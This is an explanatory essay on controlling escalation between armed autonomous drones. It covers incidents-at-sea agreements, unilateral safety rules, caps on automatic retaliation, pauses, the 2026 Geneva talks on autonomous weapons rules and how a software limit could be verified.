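During the 1960s, American and Soviet ships and aircraft regularly harassed each other at sea, and some collided. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required captains to keep clear of each other's formations and forbade them to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships. It did not limit how many ships either side could have. The two navies exchanged information about collisions and met every year to discuss what had gone wrong.

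The agreement mainly addressed inadvertent escalation, in which one captain mistakes another's show of resolve for the start of an attack. It needed both governments' consent, but compliance was easy to check because a captain could see whether the other ship's guns were pointing at him.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre have proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. Horowitz describes it as a forum for sharing information about deploying military systems that use machine learning, and suggests it could build on existing US-China talks about incidents at sea. If the agreement also included rules of conduct, a patrol drone might have to stay 500 metres from a foreign vessel, keep its targeting radar off and signal before any sudden turn. The other side could use its own sensors to check that the drone complied.

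The model fits machines imperfectly. A missile in a vertical tube does not visibly point at anything, so a drone armed with one may give less warning than a gun turret. Annual meetings would also be too slow in a crisis, when a navy would need to explain an accidental shot within minutes. But regular contact could make such an explanation more believable. It would also let one side report that the other's drones kept making the same dangerous turn, which a software update could then correct in all of them.

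### Shugart's game

Tom Shugart, a retired American submarine commander at CNAS, wanted to know what to do without a willing partner for an agreement. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes a tabletop game he convened with the Hoover Institution. He had found that existing rules for ships and aircraft either covered only crewed craft or required precautions that an uncrewed vessel cannot take, such as keeping a lookout on duty. So he drafted options ranging from an American statement of good practice to extensive negotiations with China.

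Experts played through a crisis set six years in the future. China was pressing the Philippines in disputed waters, and the United States sent an aircraft carrier and its escorts to help. Both powers had large numbers of uncrewed submarines, boats and aircraft. The players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules even if China rejected them, or agreed to them and then broke them.

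Shugart gives three reasons. The United States would give up little, because it would probably program its craft to behave that way anyway. A public declaration would put pressure on China and let the United States set the terms of later talks. And even if Chinese craft behaved dangerously, American craft would not add to the confusion, just as a careful driver has fewer accidents even among reckless drivers.

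The comparison with driving holds if each side's mistakes add to the total. Suppose American drones cause a collision in one encounter in 10,000, and Chinese drones do the same. Together they cause about 2 collisions per 10,000 encounters. If new rules cut the number caused by American drones by four-fifths, the total falls by 40 per cent, to 1.2, even if China changes nothing.

If Chinese commanders learned that American drones always moved aside, they could clear a disputed area by steering at the drones. China could then approach more often, and the benefit of moving aside would disappear once the number of encounters rose by two-thirds. A better rule would specify when a drone gives way and when it holds its course, as the rules for crewed ships do. The drones would still be predictable, but steering at them wouldn't always make them move.

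The first reason is weaker than it looks, because if the United States would program its drones the same way without a declaration, the declaration changes only what China knows. Informing China is still useful, and China could easily check the rules for avoiding collisions by watching what the drones do when they meet other vessels. It could not check the rules for returning fire until somebody shoots.

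It is uncertain whether a declaration would put real pressure on Beijing, and Shugart expects negotiations to be "a tough slog". The players' conclusion also rests on expert judgement rather than a measured accident rate. It is most convincing for navigation. Holding fire unilaterally is riskier because, as Breaking Defense notes, both naval history and Chinese doctrine point to the advantage of striking first.

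### A cap on automatic replies

Rules of navigation do not help much after the first shot. A circuit breaker is meant for the stronger response that might follow. It halts automated action at a set threshold so that people can decide what to do. The closest equivalent in the American directive is the requirement to stop or ask an operator. That requirement depends on time, area and similar limits, not on how fast an exchange of fire is growing, so two drones could badly damage each other well inside their permitted area.

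Suppose that patrol drones A and B each carry 24 small missiles and respond to every salvo ten seconds later with one twice as large. A mistakes sunlight on the water for a launch and fires one missile. For simplicity, both drones shoot down or dodge every incoming missile. In the capped versions of this example, a drone needs a person's approval to fire more than two missiles at the other drone, but it can still shoot down incoming missiles without approval.

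| Seconds after the mistake | No cap | Both capped at two | Only A capped at two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (A fires) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 (B fires) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 (A fires) | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 (B fires) | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 40 (A fires) | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 (B fires) | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 (A fires) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **48** | **4** | **6** |

Without a cap, the drones fire everything they have within a minute. With caps on both, the automatic exchange ends after 20 seconds and four missiles. The cap limits the total damage however badly the designers chose the response, though it does not prevent the mistake or make the software less aggressive. This limit is useful because neither side can test the two programs together. Forgiving some shots, as the successful programs in the repeated prisoner's dilemma did, would lower the feedback gain but would not limit the total damage.

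The last column is perhaps the most encouraging, because A's cap works even though B has none. B only retaliates, and soon has nothing to retaliate against. A government could therefore adopt a cap without its rival's consent. The protection fails if B wants a fight, since B can keep firing at a drone that is waiting for permission to shoot back. A may then lose the drone, but in wargames and surveys, American teams and officers tolerated that better than losing a crewed aircraft.

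A cap on missiles fired is harder to apply to a large group of drones. If 50 drones on each side may fire two missiles each, an exchange could still reach 200 missiles. Each group could share a limit of ten instead, but its drones would have to tell each other how many they had fired. If jamming blocked those messages, the drones could not keep count and would have to either stop firing or risk exceeding the limit.

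An enemy who knows the limit might also try to use it up with decoys. Exempting interception reduces this problem, because shots at decoys then count as self-defense and the drone can still fire its two missiles at the other craft. But the exemption has to be narrow, because a missile that destroys incoming weapons may also be able to sink a boat, and software may confuse a boat with an incoming weapon.

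Keeping the limit secret would make it harder to exploit, but also harder for a rival to rely on. The rival could test it only by surviving an exchange of fire. Even then, it would not know whether the drone had stopped firing because it reached its limit, ran out of missiles or received an order to stop.

### Why a pause is harder to adopt

A navy could order its drones to stop all attacks for a short time. If both sides did so, they would have time to find out what had happened. But unlike the exchange that paused trading in 2010, a navy can stop only its own weapons, and its rival might use the pause to strike.

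Let *p* be the chance that the rival strikes during the pause, and *D* the value of what it could destroy. Let *q* be the chance that the exchange grows into a battle without a pause, and *W* the cost of that battle. If the pause would prevent the battle, it is worth taking when

p × D < q × W

Suppose a battle would cost $10 billion and has a 2 per cent chance of happening, so avoiding it is worth $200 million. The pause then makes sense if it exposes only ten drones worth $2 million each, even when the rival is certain to destroy them all. If it also exposes a $2 billion destroyer, it makes sense only when the chance of a strike is below 10 per cent, and counting the crew's lives would lower that figure. The calculation slightly overstates the case for the pause, because a strike during it could start the battle anyway.

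A pause is easiest to accept when uncrewed craft are far ahead of the ships and people they protect, and hardest when fleets are close together, which is when it would be most useful.

The two sides could agree on a common signal to stop, but each would worry that the other might fake it. American policy would probably rule out such a signal anyway, because the memorandum of June 2026 requires that no company or adversary be able to disable an AI system on which American forces depend. Each government would have to keep control of its own shutoff and trust the other to use one.

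A rival cannot tell whether a drone's software has paused or is taking aim. Withdrawing the drone takes longer than pausing and may give up disputed water, but it is easier to believe because the rival can follow the drone's course on radar.

Any circuit breaker that pauses weapons can itself cause accidents, as the standby procedure for Patriot launchers did in 2003. A navy would need to test how its weapons restart after a pause as carefully as it tests how they stop.

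### The decision in Geneva

On November 21, 2026, governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to write a text. *The Science Diplomat* reports in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that the governments did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The conference works by consensus, so either country could block a treaty there.

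The American position has a precedent in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States introduced in 2023. That declaration is also nonbinding. Sixty countries have endorsed it, according to Horowitz. Binding rules would be stronger in principle, but a government that expects its rivals to cheat may not want to accept them. In the June memorandum, the White House accuses competitors of using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

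Castellanos-Jankiewicz argued for a treaty shortly before the conference. He argues that the laws of war assume a person makes a distinct decision to attack, whereas in a swarm the decision may emerge from many machines sharing data. He adds that nobody can properly predict or explain beforehand what some of these weapons will do, and that a court may find no person who intended a particular death. He wants enforceable duties on states and liability for manufacturers. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons.

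Opponents reply that existing law already makes commanders responsible for the weapons they launch. They may be right about blame, but the law does little to keep a clash from spreading, because a court might not hold an admiral responsible for a drone's first shot until years after the exchange of fire that followed.

The treaty debate is mostly about unlawful killing, and a treaty that satisfied everyone on that subject could still allow two lawful weapons to escalate against each other. Requiring a person to approve each attack would help, because it would slow the exchange to human speed. A ban on automatic retaliation would also help, and it could exempt missile defence. The experts' latest draft covers human control before and during the use of a weapon. Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that once jamming cuts a drone's link, human control is limited to the instructions the drone received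 before launch.

Timing is another difficulty, because the experts' text is not due until late 2028. The United States plans to have a new command for uncrewed forces operating by October 1, 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). In Ukraine, new drones and the defences against them have been superseded within months. A text that names particular technologies could be out of date before anyone signs it. A general requirement for human control would avoid this problem but leave governments to argue about what it means.

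### Checking a limit that exists only in software

Even a binding treaty would need a way to catch a government that broke it. Fujimoto and Benz compare the problem with nuclear arms control. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 missiles but could keep the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Experts could check the measurement against an objective standard, so the two sides did not have to trust each other.

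Fujimoto and Benz find no equivalent for AI. Researchers are trying to work out what a neural network does by examining its internal parts, but their methods cannot yet provide evidence that all experts would accept. An inspector would also have to understand how a drone behaves in situations nobody has tested, and governments have good reason to keep their code secret.

If both governments allowed inspections and one had secretly removed the two-missile cap from 50 of its 1,000 drones, inspectors who examined 59 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the altered drones. Checking that many would be manageable if the cap were a piece of hardware. But the cap is software, so crews with a day's notice could reload the approved version on all 50 and remove the cap again after the inspectors left.

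Inspectors could take a digital fingerprint of the approved program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. Checking it later would show whether a drone was still running that program, provided the drone's computer reported the fingerprint correctly, but not whether the program was safe. Even harmless routine updates would change the fingerprint, so inspectors would have to approve every new version.

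Records of each attack could help after an incident. The Senate committee's draft would require such records for American weapons, although only for American use. A government could share them with a rival to show that a shot was a mistake, but it could also edit them first. The rival could also examine any wreckage, which is harder to alter. Ukrainian experts could read the code in the drone from the Zaporizhzhia strike because nobody had encrypted it, but a military that wanted to hide its rules could easily encrypt the code.

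It may therefore be more practical to limit things that inspectors can count. A drone patrol boat with only two launch tubes cannot fire more than two missiles without reloading, whatever its software allows. A small fuel tank limits how far it can chase an intruder. Satellites might spot a new type of boat with more tubes, and replacing a fleet takes much longer than changing its software. These limits are cruder than software rules, because the boat would also have only two missiles when a real attack came. A navy that feared such an attack could get round the limit by building more boats, so an agreement would have to count the boats as well as the tubes.
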